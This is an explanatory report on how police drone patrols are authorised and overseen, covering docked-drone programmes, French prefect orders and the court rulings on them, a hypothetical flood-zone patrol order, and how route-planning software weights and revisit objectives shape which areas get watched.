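# Human oversight of autonomous police drones: who sets the patrol and who checks that the drone keeps to it

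## Police drones, restricted zones and authorised limits

Police drones are small uncrewed aircraft that police forces use to search, film and keep watch. Traditionally, an officer takes the drone to the scene by car, launches it by hand and keeps it in sight for the whole flight. A docked drone is kept in a box, often on a rooftop, and an officer elsewhere in the city can launch it remotely. In 2018, police in Chula Vista, California, began flying drones from the roof of their headquarters to emergency calls. In *Regulating Police Robots*, the legal scholars Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari call this a novel experiment. Some forces now also use docked drones for patrols, in which the drone flies a stored route while an officer watches the video.

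Most of the important choices about an autonomous police drone patrol come before take-off. Somebody decides which streets the drone will watch and what it will look for. Software may then plan the route, and the officer on duty may do little more than follow the flight on a screen. Overseeing the patrol therefore means knowing who made the earlier choices and being able to check that the drone kept to them.

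### From the dock and back

The dock shelters the drone, charges it and connects it to the operators' network. In *Drone Debrief*, an article from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), David Cameron, who created the police drone programme in Campbell, California, describes a launch: "The box opens up, the drone spins up, takes off", and it follows a pre-programmed route to the call. Sterling Heights, Michigan, has three docks and can launch a drone in as little as 20 seconds, according to FireRescue1's *Mich. city launches first responder drone program for faster scene views* (2026).

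The drone steers by waypoints, a list of coordinates that the ground software sends to it. Satellite positioning gives the aircraft its location, and the autopilot corrects heading and height until it reaches each point in turn. Many models can also avoid obstacles on the way. The camera usually combines several sensors. CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a brief from a US centre that evaluates police technology, gives the example of the Skydio X10, which often carries a narrow camera for detail, a wide-angle one for context and a thermal one. The dock connects to the X10 through its own radio, and the connection moves to the mobile phone network when the drone flies out of range. The link carries both video and commands, so an operator who loses it can neither see through the camera nor control the drone. The aircraft then follows instructions already stored on board.

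Batteries limit how long police drones can fly. Manufacturers advertise flights of about 40 to 55 minutes for the models that CJTTEC describes, after which the drone returns to its dock and lands without help. Charging then takes a long time. Police in Redmond, Washington, complained to CJTTEC that they could not swap the batteries of their docked drones quickly, and that responses suffered. Singapore has tried to solve this problem with larger boxes that hold spare batteries and interchangeable cameras. DroneXL (2026) reports that these boxes let the drones keep working for long periods without manual help.

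In May 2020, when COVID-19 restrictions had emptied Singapore's industrial estates, police and government engineers tried using docked drones to look for break-ins there. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *On Assignment* describes one patrol as seen from a roof. The panels of a box slid open and a 10 kg drone rose out. It crossed the estate, stopping at preset waypoints, and sent live video to a command centre, which could pass the pictures on to officers on foot. As it returned, a second drone finished its automated checks and left to cover another part of the estate.

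### How much the machine does

"Autonomous" covers several different arrangements. In remote piloting, an officer controls the drone from a distance, though the drone may still automatically avoid obstacles. In pre-programmed flight, someone sets the destination or route beforehand and the autopilot flies it, while a person watches and can override it. Isaacs and colleagues call this supervisory control. They reserve "executive control" for a robot that receives only a high-level goal and works out the rest.

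Automatic dispatch refers to how a drone is launched, not how it flies afterwards. A gunshot detector can trigger a take-off with minimal human involvement. Miami Beach police have been testing a feature that uses the location signal from an officer's body-worn camera to send a drone overhead during a traffic stop. CJTTEC describes software, now owned by the police-technology company Flock Safety, that can determine whether an emergency call warrants a drone and launch the nearest one. In most US programmes, however, a person still listens to the calls and decides whether to send a drone.

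A drone that changes its own plan is the hardest to oversee. *UAVs Meet Agentic AI* (Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee, 2025) contrasts drones that follow a script written before the flight with "agentic" ones that reorder their tasks in the air as conditions change. The survey covers what such systems can be built to do in fields from farming to disaster response, so it is weak evidence of what police use. The police patrols documented so far follow preset routes. Drones already make small departures from their routes, such as swerving round a crane, but abandoning a route to follow a person is a much larger step because it changes the drone's task as well as its path.

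A single flight can also pass through more than one of these arrangements. It may start automatically, follow a stored route and end with an officer steering the camera towards a doorway. Miami Beach police can launch drones autonomously but fly most missions by hand, because the city is dense and the pilots work closely with officers on the street. Knowing that a programme is called autonomous is therefore little help in establishing who controlled the drone at a critical moment.

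### Calls and patrols

Most docked police drones in the United States respond to calls. In these programmes, usually called drone as first responder (DFR), operators remotely launch pre-positioned drones to emergency calls, often before officers arrive. CJTTEC divides the work into five stages. Staff first decide whether a call merits a drone and whether the weather and airspace allow one. They then launch the drone, watch the scene and report what they see, bring the drone back, and record the mission. Each flight is therefore linked to a call, with a time, place and reason that somebody can look up later.

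Police send a drone on patrol without a call to respond to, either because they think something might happen or because they want people to see that police are present. The decision behind any one flight may be weeks old. The published policies of US police forces in Chula Vista, Brookhaven in Georgia and Montgomery County in Maryland all prohibit using drones for random surveillance. A scheduled patrol of a closed area need not fall under that ban, but police have to justify it with something other than a call log.

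Docked patrols are rarer, and the clearest examples come from Asia. In May 2025 Hong Kong police began flying them along the fences of the northern border. The Standard's *Hong Kong police launch three month drone patrol trial in two districts* reported that two officers would oversee the system, and that police expected it to cut an hour-long patrol to 15 to 20 minutes. By the end of the year the force had flown 664 automatic patrols there, roughly three a day, according to The Star's *Hong Kong police to expand drone patrols to Peak, Cheung Chau, Lamma* (2026). The drone follows a preset route without human intervention while an officer monitors the flight and the live footage. The Hong Kong Police Force's *Pilot Scheme for 'Operational Deployment of Drones'* extended docked patrols to the island of Cheung Chau and the Peak in January 2026. According to Ma's *Police to launch drone patrols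 in Hong Kong urban areas on Friday*, a superintendent said the force hopes eventually to give every police district its own system.

Even there, automatic patrol is a small part of police flying. The Hong Kong Security Bureau's *Examination of Estimates of Expenditure 2026-27* puts the force's drone operations in 2025–26 at 11,828. That total covers a different period from the patrol figure and may count flights differently, but these differences can't explain so large a gap.

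Singapore's police have flown drone patrols from eight docks since May 2026, with operators at a command centre overseeing them remotely, according to the Singapore Police Force's *From Frontlines to Frontiers* (2026). The drones fly pre-planned patrols over places where police presence is thin, such as industrial waterfronts, and respond to incidents from the same docks. In Britain, police made about 70,000 drone flights in a year, but the National Police Chiefs' Council's *Transforming Policing from Above* describes the use of drones as first responders (DFR) as still in trials.

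### What the American numbers count

The largest figures are American, and they describe how far police are permitted to fly drones. US rules normally require a drone pilot to keep the aircraft in sight, which limits coverage to a mile or a mile and a half around the launch site. Flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), in which nobody on the ground watches the aircraft directly, can at least double that radius. A police force needs a waiver from the FAA for BVLOS flight, at least until the agency's proposed general rule changes that requirement.

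In spring 2025 the FAA simplified the application, and most approvals now take about a week. Using records that the FAA released under freedom-of-information law, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, reported that over 1,000 public safety agencies had received the relevant waivers by February 2026 (Lipton, 2026, *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country*). The FAA had granted only 976 between 2018 and April 2025. Karp (2026), in *Are New Police Drone Programs A Big Help Or Big Brother?*, gives a consistent intermediate count of 410 approvals in the first two months of the new process, out of some 1,400 ever granted.

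EFF's waiver total includes fire and emergency-management agencies, and EFF notes that not every police department with a waiver has started flying. CJTTEC estimates that 1,700 agencies use drones in some way and that only "several dozen" run a DFR programme, but says nobody knows the exact number. Several dozen looks low, given that Flock Safety alone told Karp that it had DFR contracts with 85 police departments, although a contract can precede the first flight by months. The waiver total is best read as the number of agencies that want to fly this way and have cleared one hurdle, rather than the number already doing so.

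The FAA decides when, where and how an aircraft may fly. Other law governs whether police may watch a given person or garden, so a police force can comply fully with FAA rules and still break that law.

### On route and still unlawful

A patrol strategy is the standing choice of where, when and why a drone patrols, what it looks for and what takes priority. A route plan is the specific path and timing the drone follows to carry out that strategy. In Hong Kong, the police made the strategic decision to patrol the border and the Peak. According to the Hong Kong Police Force, the docking system draws up the flight plans and flies the missions along preset routes, so software helps produce the route plan.

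Authorised limits restrict where, when, how high and for what purpose a police force may fly a drone, which sensors and payload it may carry, and how the force may use the data. Miami Beach police may fly no higher than 150 feet. Hong Kong police confine patrols to public areas unless they need evidence for a specific investigation. Karp reports that Minnesota law requires police to delete drone video within seven days unless it is part of an active investigation. One document may set most of the limits, as a prefect's order does in France, or they may be spread across a federal waiver, a state statute and the force's own policy manual.

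At least 18 US states, by CJTTEC's count, require a warrant before police use a drone for surveillance or to gather evidence, with narrow exceptions for emergencies and for an owner's consent. Suppose that police in one of these states program a nightly route past the back garden of a man they suspect of dealing in stolen goods. They have no warrant and no exception applies, so the patrol is unlawful before the drone takes off. The drone then follows the route exactly every night. A compliance check, which compares what the authorisation allows with what the drone did, would find nothing wrong if it covered only the waypoints.

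Staying on route is useful evidence of how the aircraft flew, but rather poor evidence that the patrol kept to its authorised limits. Karp points out that drones record along the whole flight path, not just at the destination, and EFF adds that turning drone footage into material for licence-plate readers takes very little extra software. A force could therefore change what a patrol collects without changing its route, and the flight log would look the same. A departure from the route may also be justified, for example to avoid a helicopter.

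### Closed to people, closed to the drone

"Restricted" has two meanings in this field. Police use it for ground that the public may not enter, such as an evacuated street. Isaacs and colleagues use it in this sense when they mention robots with software that detects "a person in a restricted area". Aviation authorities use it for airspace that aircraft may not enter without permission. In the United States, this includes the airspace around some military sites, and temporary flight restrictions can close the airspace over a sporting event or an emergency scene. From here on, "restricted zone" means an area closed to the public that the drone patrols, and "no-fly area" means an area closed to the drone.

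Police evacuation zones and airspace restrictions can overlap. After a disaster, for example, police may evacuate a neighbourhood while the aviation regulator closes the airspace above it to everyone without authorisation. The evacuation order gives the police a reason to patrol, but their drone still needs authorisation to fly there.

### A flooded district

In a hypothetical case, a river has flooded part of a city. Police evacuate a district 600 metres long and 400 metres wide and close it for three nights. A dock-based drone patrols the district from 20:00 to 06:00 to detect people entering. Occupied homes stand across the street from the cordon. The district contains a hospital with a helipad, which is a no-fly area for the drone.

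The district covers 24 hectares, a small area for a drone. A 20-minute flight can cover about 150 hectares, according to a Hong Kong commander quoted in The Standard's *Police expand drone patrols to Peak outlying islands to combat crime*. At that rate, one sweep of the flooded district would take just over three minutes, though finding one person among dark buildings probably calls for slower flying. Battery life limits the patrol more than area does. Covering ten hours would take fifteen 40-minute flights back to back, with no battery reserve and no time to charge. The police will need a dock that swaps batteries or a second aircraft, or they will have to accept gaps in the watch.

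The patrol strategy here is to watch the closed district at night for people coming in. The route plan might be a loop inside the cordon that bends round the helipad. The authorised limits have to cover what the camera films as well as where the drone flies, because a drone hovering just inside the cordon can film the bedrooms across the street without leaving the restricted zone.

The route plan doesn't cover what the drone may do after it detects someone. For example, at two in the morning the thermal camera may pick up a person wading in from the edge of the district, who could be a thief or a resident coming back for her medicine. The drone has then done what the police sent it to do, which is detect people entering. If the person turns round and walks home across the street, the supervisor, the officer watching the flight, can keep the camera on them or stop following them. The authorised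 limits cover that choice only if somebody thought of it before the first launch.

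## Who may authorise a patrol

Before sending a drone over the flooded district, French police would have to apply for a signed order from the prefect, who represents the national government in a department (one of about a hundred administrative areas). French law sets out this procedure in unusual detail, and judges have reviewed a series of these orders since 2025, so France is a good example of how permission for a patrol works and where it fails.

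Four bodies share the decision. Parliament lists the purposes for which police may film from the air and bans some techniques. The prefect decides whether a particular operation serves one of those purposes and sets its area, its duration and the number of cameras. Police commanders write the request and, once the prefect issues the order, choose when to fly within its limits. The drone unit flies the patrol and operates the camera.

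Each body may add detail to the decision of the body above it but may not widen that decision. A prefect can let a deputy sign, which is routine in French administration, but cannot leave the police to judge whether they need the drone. A commander can move the patrol between streets inside the authorised area, but needs a new order to add a street outside it or to give the drone unit a new purpose during the patrol.

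### Why the Paris flights stopped in 2020

In spring 2020, Paris police used drones to check that people were obeying the COVID-19 lockdown. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, and the Ligue des droits de l'homme, a human-rights group, challenged this in court. The state replied that the drones flew at 80 to 100 metres with a wide-angle view, and that officers neither zoomed in nor kept recordings.

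On 18 May the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ordered the police to stop. The judge considered what the drones could do as well as how the police said they used them. The drones had an optical zoom and could fly lower, and no technical barrier stopped officers from zooming in or descending, so the footage could identify people. Such filming counts as processing personal data, so the state needed a regulation adopted after an opinion from the data protection authority, the CNIL. It had no such regulation.

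The police then added software that blurred people in the video. In December 2020 the court also stopped them from using drones to watch demonstrations in Paris, because they still collected clear images before the software blurred them. The CNIL sanctioned the interior ministry a few weeks later. The flights were unlawful because the state had never made rules for them, so nobody had to prove that an officer had misused a camera.

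### What the 2022 law requires

Parliament's first attempt to supply those rules failed in May 2021, when the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews statutes before they take effect, struck down the main drone provisions. A second law followed on 24 January 2022. It lets the national police and the gendarmerie, the military force that polices mostly rural areas, film from the air for six purposes:

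- preventing assault, theft and trafficking in places particularly exposed to them, and protecting public buildings at risk;
- keeping order at gatherings that could cause serious disturbances;
- preventing terrorism;
- regulating traffic, for public order and safety only;
- watching borders for irregular crossings;
- rescuing people.

Filming for these purposes must still be strictly necessary, and it may not be permanent. Drones may not record sound or carry facial recognition, and police may not link the drone system automatically to other files of personal data. That wording could be read as allowing police to record first and then run facial recognition on a computer at the station. The Conseil constitutionnel ruled out that reading in January 2022.

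Article L. 242-5 of the internal security code, summarised in the CNIL's *Les caméras aéroportées (notamment les drones)*, requires eight items in the request. Police must name the service responsible for the operation, state the purpose, and justify the need for a drone in enough detail for the prefect to judge whether its use is proportionate. They must describe the equipment and say how many cameras may record at the same time. They must also explain how they will inform the public, where that applies, and give the duration and geographical area they want.

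The justification is the most important item. Before signing, the prefect has to be satisfied that the police cannot use means that intrude less on privacy, or that those means would seriously endanger officers. The equipment description also matters, because the prefect needs details of the lens to judge a claim that the drone flies too high to identify anyone. But the police do not have to state how much of the flight the drone controls itself. A prefect could approve a hand-flown drone and a docked one on the same form, and would learn of the difference only if the police mentioned it under equipment.

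The prefect answers with a written, reasoned decision. It must state the patrol's purpose and cover no more area than that purpose strictly requires. It lasts at most three months, or only as long as the event if police want to watch a gathering, and the prefect can end it at any time. Renewing it requires proof that a drone is still the only way to achieve the purpose. That condition would probably be hard to meet year after year for daily border patrols like Hong Kong's.

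The prefect limits how many cameras may record at once, taking account of other orders already in force in the same area. Without this limit, several modest orders could add up to dense surveillance of one neighbourhood. The interior minister also sets a maximum for each department.

### The decree and the prefect's burden

A decree of 19 April 2023 set out the detailed rules, and four sets of challengers asked the courts to annul it. The Conseil d'État (2024) rejected all of their claims on 30 December 2024. It held that Parliament had set the purposes, so they could not be challenged as too vague in a case against the decree. It also held that the decree did not have to cover every situation in which police might fly drones. Each force could set out use cases and instructions in its own operating doctrine, which it would send to the CNIL.

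The challengers lost, but the decision set out prefects' duties to the public. Prefects must rule out less intrusive means before every authorisation and, as far as possible, publish each order early enough for someone to challenge it in court. Police may keep recording a home or its entrance only where objective circumstances, such as the speed of the flight or the layout of the buildings, make it impossible to stop recording.

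So the decree survived largely because prefects are supposed to check each case. This is a heavy load, since prefectures issued 1,800 authorisations in 2024, or about five a day (Dupont 2026, *Le droit des drones en question*). If some prefectures copied a standard justification from one order to the next, the decree's main safeguard would not work in practice.

### Orders in front of a judge

Most of the known rulings come from an emergency procedure in which a judge has 48 hours to decide. The judge suspends an order only if the matter is urgent and the order seriously and manifestly breaches a fundamental freedom. A refusal to suspend an order therefore does not mean that the judge found it lawful in every respect.

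The protests of 10 September 2025, called under the slogan "Bloquons tout" ("Let's block everything"), led to several legal tests of drone authorisations within days. In Essonne, south of Paris, the prefect allowed four drone cameras from 05:00 to 23:00 over the entire area of the department covered by the national police. Vigie Liberté, a civil-liberties association, challenged the order, and the Tribunal administratif de Versailles (2025) suspended it. The prefect's evidence consisted of screenshots of social media posts and an extract from a national newspaper, none of which mentioned action planned in Essonne. The order had no map or list of towns, and the prefect had not shown why street cameras and the officers already on duty would not be enough.

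On the same day, the Tribunal administratif de Rouen (2025) left in force an order for the port of Dieppe. The order allowed two drones with one camera each, from 06:00 to 18:00, in an area that the prefect had mapped and described road by road. The judge accepted that organisers had not declared their gatherings, that the "yellow vest" protesters of 2018 had occupied many sites at once, and that street cameras did not cover all the places where people were likely to gather. The prefecture had also published the order on its website and held a press conference.

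The Dieppe challengers pointed out that a drone was already watching the coast. The judge replied that the police had permission to use that drone only to stop migrants putting to sea, so they could not use it to watch a crowd in town. The purpose written in an order binds the police even when a suitable drone is already flying nearby.

An order can avoid suspension without a precise map, however. A week later the Tribunal administratif de Cergy-Pontoise (2025), sitting with three judges, refused to suspend an order covering the whole of Val-d'Oise, north of Paris, which allowed two cameras from 07:00 to 21:00. The prefects of Essonne and Val-d'Oise both argued that nobody could predict where protesters would go. But the Val-d'Oise prefect could cite events there eight days earlier, when people tried to block a motorway and railway lines and force their way into a shopping centre. The Val-d'Oise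 order also limited flights to places where police were running security operations.

On 11 September, the Tribunal administratif de Paris (2025) suspended an order authorising four cameras over Paris and three neighbouring departments from 05:00 to 23:59. The police prefect's evidence that the protests would continue came from three social media accounts, and transport was running without significant disruption. Across these rulings, local evidence seems to have mattered more than the size of the area, but different judges made them in a hurry, so it would be unwise to infer a precise rule.

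The closest case to a routine patrol is an older one, from June 2025, when the prefect of Bas-Rhin, on the German border, authorised two weeks of drone surveillance along four roads and their "surroundings", with up to three cameras. The Tribunal administratif de Strasbourg (2025) suspended the order. At the hearing the prefect's representative spoke of smuggling and drugs, but the order mentioned only illegal immigration, so the judge assessed it on that purpose alone. The prefect reported that arrests of people without papers had risen from 177 in April to 239 in May. The judge noted that these figures counted arrests rather than crossings, and that the roads were not in the districts next to the border. The prefect's side could not say how much the drones could see when asked.

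Court hearings often take place after flights are allowed to start. Vigie Liberté said that the Val-d'Oise order appeared at 21:45 for a start at 07:00 the next morning, and the hearing took place at noon. In Essonne the hearing began four and a half hours after the first permitted flight. A court can cut short a one-day order, but police may already have done much of the filming, and an order that nobody notices never reaches a judge.

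Rescue flights must also meet these tests. In September 2026, in a case brought by Vigie Liberté, a court stopped the gendarmerie from using drones for rescue operations in the Alpine department of Haute-Savoie because it found the prefect's authorisation disproportionate (Boero, 2026, *Les drones de la gendarmerie interdits de vol en Haute-Savoie*). Police planning a patrol over a flood could easily make the same mistake, since everyone involved would assume that the purpose was beyond dispute.

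### Changes proposed in 2026

In 2026, French deputies argued over whether a prefect should be able to authorise a drone before putting the order in writing. An earlier version of the government's security bill, known as RIPOST, contained an emergency procedure in article 14. That article was gone by early July, when Ciotti, Allegret-Pilot and colleagues (2026) proposed to restore it in *Amendement N°808*. Under their text, a prefect facing an unforeseeable and imminent threat to people's safety could authorise a drone by any traceable means. The prefect would have to put the order in writing within an hour, or the drone would have to stop, and the permission would last 72 hours at most. Ciotti and his colleagues did not move the amendment, though other deputies tabled similar ones.

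In an objection filed in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, the objectors noted that the Conseil constitutionnel had struck down a comparable procedure in January 2022. Parliament had not specified in that version what police must tell the official who decides, and the objectors argued that the new version still did not. A prefect told only by telephone that "there is a riot" cannot really assess whether a drone is necessary.

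Parliament passed RIPOST in July. On 14 August the Conseil constitutionnel approved most of the law and struck down several parts, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). The July amendments are evidence of what deputies wanted, but the current text of article L. 242-5 may differ, so a prefect would have to check it before giving permission by telephone. An order written in advance, like the one for the flooded district below, does not depend on the emergency procedure.

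A separate bill would let municipal police, who answer to mayors, use drones too. *Amendement N°CL416* (Pauget and Marion, 2026), which a committee adopted in April, would make this an experiment outside the security code but keep the code's limits on sound, facial recognition and data. Deputies from the left-wing group La France insoumise wanted to delete the whole article from the bill. In their explanation to the Assemblée nationale, they argued that repeating existing safeguards would only normalise drone surveillance.

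### Permission to fly and permission to watch

The prefect's order allows police to film, but it does not settle whether the drone is fit to fly or may enter a given airspace. Dupont explains that French police drones count as state aircraft and fall outside the European rules for civil drones, and that a separate regulation of March 2023 governs how they fly. Police need to comply with both the order and the regulation.

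The two permissions are even more separate in the United States. An FAA waiver for flight beyond visual line of sight concerns the safety of other aircraft and people on the ground. When the agency wrote its general rule for small drones in 2016, it treated privacy as outside the rule's scope. A police department can therefore get permission to fly across a whole city without telling the FAA whom it wants to watch. State law, including any warrant requirement, and the department's own policy govern whom it may watch.

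Some places add a vote by elected representatives. Since 2022, California has required police to get approval from their governing body, usually the city council, for a public policy on "military equipment", a category that includes unarmed drones. Oakland also has a broader ordinance on surveillance technology. Before approving a new system, its council must find that the benefits outweigh the costs and that no alternative with less effect on civil liberties would work as well. A French prefect applies a similar test, but the Oakland council applies its test to a technology and its permitted uses rather than to individual patrols.

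The New York City Police Department shows how much can depend on internal rules. When it launched its drone programme in December 2018, the department published a list of permitted uses, including searches for missing people, hostage situations and crowds at large events. It ruled out routine patrol. Any other public-safety or emergency use needed the approval of the chief of department, the highest-ranking uniformed officer. (New York's surveillance disclosure law makes the police publish such policies but gives the council no veto over them.)

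Under those 2018 rules, the chief of department could have approved a night patrol of a flooded district, but a precinct commander could not have. Requiring approval from someone so senior is a real restraint. However, the catch-all provision sets hardly any test for that approval, and the chief belongs to the organisation that wants to fly the drone. A French prefect is outside the police service making the request, but is also responsible for public order and may be inclined to agree.

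### Broad or narrow orders

Police argue for broad authority mainly on grounds of speed. Supporters of the emergency procedure told the Assemblée nationale that paperwork can delay a drone during a riot, when every minute matters. In court, prefects added that crowds move quickly and that organisers of undeclared protests can use a published map to see where police will be watching. The Bas-Rhin prefect made a similar argument about smugglers and migrants, who can share a ground patrol's position within minutes. Drones can also show commanders where officers are needed, so that fewer have to wait on standby.

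Civil-liberties groups answer that when an order is broad, such as one covering a whole department for a whole day, nobody can check whether a particular flight was necessary, because the order never tied the flight to a need. Most of the people under the drone will also have nothing to do with the reason for the flight. The Essonne order covered parks, woods and housing estates, and Vigie Liberté put the number of residents exposed at over a million. In the Assemblée nationale, deputies from La France insoumise proposed keeping drones away from political and trade-union gatherings altogether. They cited the Defender of Rights, France's official rights watchdog, who has found the privacy guarantees insufficient.

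The police are right that a prefect cannot map a riot in advance, but a prefect can sometimes name the likely places instead of issuing a broad order. In three orders for Gironde, the area around Bordeaux, the prefect listed or mapped likely gathering places such as roundabouts, car parks, stations, toll plazas and industrial estates, although nobody knew where protesters would go. The orders ran for 38 hours, and the Tribunal administratif de Bordeaux (2025) refused to suspend them, partly because these rural areas had no fixed cameras and few gendarmes to spare.

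The argument for a broad authorisation is much weaker for a restricted zone. Police have drawn the cordon themselves, so they know exactly what area it covers, and they usually know how many nights they will keep it closed. They could also prepare a template before the flood season and fill in the map and the evidence on the day. That would save most of the time that a standing authorisation saves, and a judge could still see why the drone was there.

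### An order for the flooded district

Suppose the flooded district is in France, and thieves broke into eleven homes there during an evacuation two years ago. The flood has cut the power to the street cameras, and officers cannot safely wade through the streets in the dark. The police need facts like these to justify a patrol. A general statement that floods attract looters would probably be no more convincing than the screenshots from Essonne.

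The prefect must also choose the right purpose for the patrol. Preventing theft in an exposed place fits the facts best. Police may also fly drones for rescue, but the Conseil d'État took this to mean rescues directly linked to their other public-security work. Police looking for burglars cannot use the wider powers that firefighters have under a separate legal regime for floods and other natural risks. The CNIL notes that firefighters' drones may film even private places when strictly necessary.

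The order below covers the eight items of the request and adds a rule on following people. The last column shows which parts software could enforce, at least in principle, and which a person has to judge.

| Item | Draft order | Software or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Service | The city's police drone unit flies the patrol. The night commander is responsible for it. | Software can restrict launches to named officers. Choosing a competent unit takes judgement. |
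| Purpose | The drone looks for people entering the closed district, to prevent theft and to get anyone in danger out. Police may not use it for anything else. | Judgement |
| Necessity | Thieves struck during the last evacuation. The street cameras have no power, and foot patrols are unsafe at night. | Judgement. The prefect reviews these facts every afternoon. |
| Equipment | The drone carries one thermal and one ordinary camera. It has no microphone and no facial recognition, and nobody connects it to other police files. | Software, if someone independent checks the settings |
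| Cameras | No more than two cameras record at once. A relief drone starts recording only after the first has stopped. | Software |
| Public information | The prefecture publishes this order and its map as soon as the prefect signs. Police put up notices at the cordon and deliver leaflets to the homes opposite. | Judgement |
| Duration | Flights take place from 20:00 to 06:00 on three nights. They end sooner if residents return or the street cameras work again. | Software for the clock, judgement for ending early |
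| Area | The drone stays inside the cordon on the map and away from the hospital helipad. The camera does not target the inside or the entrance of any home. | Software for the aircraft's position, judgement for much of what the camera films |
| Following people | The drone does not follow anyone out of the district. If a person outside is in danger, the supervisor calls the rescue services. | Software can hold the drone at the cordon. Recognising danger takes judgement. |

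A limit on cameras needs careful wording because one drone can carry several. The Bas-Rhin order allowed three cameras but only one drone in the air at a time. A single Skydio X10 with three cameras could reach that camera limit, so police might read "three cameras" in an order as one drone while residents read it as three.

The legal basis for automatic detection is less clear. A program that marks a warm body on the screen is not facial recognition, but it may still be unlawful. France has a separate, experimental regime for software that analyses behaviour in footage from city cameras. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) reports that RIPOST extended this regime to 2030. The prefect should not assume that a drone order covers such software. It is safer to leave automatic alerts off until the ministry's lawyers find a clear legal basis, although somebody will then have to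 watch the thermal picture for ten hours a night.

The rule about homes causes the most difficulty for this patrol, because French law bars police from aiming the camera at the front door that a burglar in an evacuated street will eventually use. If a home or its entrance comes into view, police must stop recording at once. If they can't, they must delete the images within 48 hours unless they report an offence to the judicial authorities. The drone can therefore help officers find someone in the street and reach them quickly, but footage of the break-in should not be promised in the order.

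The resident who wades in for her medicine at two in the morning is an easier case. The supervisor can watch her while she is inside the district and send an officer to help. Once she has crossed the street towards home, the drone must stop following her.

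## How a patrol plan is computed

The draft order for the flooded district sets the patrol's hours and purpose, but not which street the drone watches first or how soon it comes back. Planning software can work out much of this, but it starts from numbers that people chose. A number that looks like a technical setting can determine which neighbourhood the police watch.

### From an instruction to a route

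*Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (Yuan, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes every step from a typed sentence to a flight path. In its example, a pilot asks to "check all forests near Purdue University within 5 km". A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, turns the request into a form with fields for starting point, target, range and number of drones. The pilot hasn't said how many drones to use, so that field defaults to one. When the pilot adds that five are available, the model updates the number and keeps the other fields unchanged.

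The language model does nothing more. A map service supplies the forests and their coordinates. A route planner then puts the stops in order, and a path planner fills in the waypoints between them, both using ordinary algorithms. The pilot can correct the result at each stage.

The planner compares routes by scoring each leg. It multiplies the resources the leg uses, such as energy, by a number α between 0 and 1, then subtracts the reward for reaching the next stop, multiplied by 1 − α. It picks the route with the lowest total among those that complete the mission and respect limits such as range. Suppose an optional detour to one street uses 4 units of energy and brings a reward of 6. With α at 0.5, the detour adds 2 − 3 = −1 to the total, so the planner includes the street. With α at 0.7, it adds 2.8 − 1.8 = 1, so the planner drops the street, even though nobody has changed the map or decided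 that the street matters less.

Yuan and colleagues give a path a worse score if it enters restricted airspace, and they weight this penalty about ten times as heavily as distance, weather and risk to people below. Because this is a penalty and not a ban, the search could in principle return a path that enters a no-fly area if it found no path that avoided one, so somebody should check the finished path against the map before take-off.

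The system succeeded on more than 97% of its medium- and long-range missions, across 2,000 pairs of US airports, and translated each instruction in under three seconds. These results provide little evidence about patrols, because the forest patrol was a demonstration and did not count towards the 97%.

A police planner needs much the same inputs, and they come from several hands.

| Input | Who normally supplies it | How it can go wrong |
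|---|---|---|
| Map | The vendor, from a mapping service. The drone's camera can add to it in flight. | A flooded road still appears as a road. |
| Time | Police, within the hours of the order | The software uses the wrong time zone or last night's end time. |
| Priorities | Police, but the vendor's defaults apply if nobody changes them | Nobody can say who chose the numbers. |
| Battery | The manufacturer states the endurance, and the drone measures the remaining charge. | Wind or cold shortens the flight. |
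| Prohibited places | The aviation authority for no-fly areas, police for the cordon and the homes opposite. The vendor usually provides the tool for loading them. | A boundary is out of date or somebody traced it badly. |

In some designs, the drone supplies camera data as well as a battery reading. In *Learn by Observation*, Fan, Chu and colleagues (2020) trained a drone to find roads with its downward-facing camera, because the roads on many maps do not line up with the real ones. At a crossroads, the drone identified the possible directions, and a user could choose between them before or during the flight. This makes the drone less dependent on a vendor's map, but anyone who later wants to know why it turned left needs the camera data as well as the map.

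### How often the drone comes back

Patrol software also needs an objective, a quantity to minimize or maximize. A common choice is revisit time, which for one place is the longest gap between successive visits as the drone repeats its route. *Persistent Monitoring of Dynamically Changing Environments Using an Unmanned Vehicle* (2018) defines the revisit time of the whole route as the largest of these gaps among its places.

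Suppose police divide the flooded district into four sectors, A to D, and the drone needs three minutes for each, including the flight to the next. If it repeats the route A-B-C-D, it returns to each sector every 12 minutes.

Now suppose sector A contains most of the shops and the commander wants a closer watch on it. The order A-B-A-C-A-D has six visits and takes 18 minutes. The drone returns to A every 6 minutes and to B, C and D every 18. A's share of the drone's time rises from a quarter to a half, and each other sector's share drops from a quarter to a sixth.

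Software that minimises the longest gap would choose the plain round, because its longest gap is 12 minutes rather than 18. It would choose the other route only if somebody gave A a higher priority. One way to use priorities is to multiply each sector's gap by its priority and minimise the largest result. If A has a priority of 1.5 and the other sectors have 1, both routes score 18. The software chooses the plain round if A's priority is below 1.5 and the route that favours A if it is above. An engineer who changes A's priority from 1.4 to 1.6 on a settings page would therefore double the watch on A and cut the watch on the other sectors by a third. Whoever is responsible for the patrol strategy should make that change, because it is a policing decision.

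*Multi-UAV Routing for Persistent Intelligence Surveillance & Reconnaissance Missions* (2017) lists other objectives, such as balancing the number of visits or giving each task its own required revisit period. A required period is probably the best choice for oversight, because people outside the police can understand it. Most residents could judge a rule that no sector goes unwatched for more than 15 minutes, which most could not do with a priority of 1.6. The rule also leaves the planner some freedom, since the route A-B-A-C-D takes 15 minutes and still visits A twice.

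Charging can make the gaps between visits much longer than these figures. A 40-minute flight allows three plain rounds and leaves four minutes to fly from and back to the dock, which is tight. If the dock then needs 30 minutes to charge the battery and there is no second drone, every sector goes unvisited for at least 42 minutes between the last round of one flight and the first round of the next. That is more than three times as long as police would have promised if they had said every 12 minutes.

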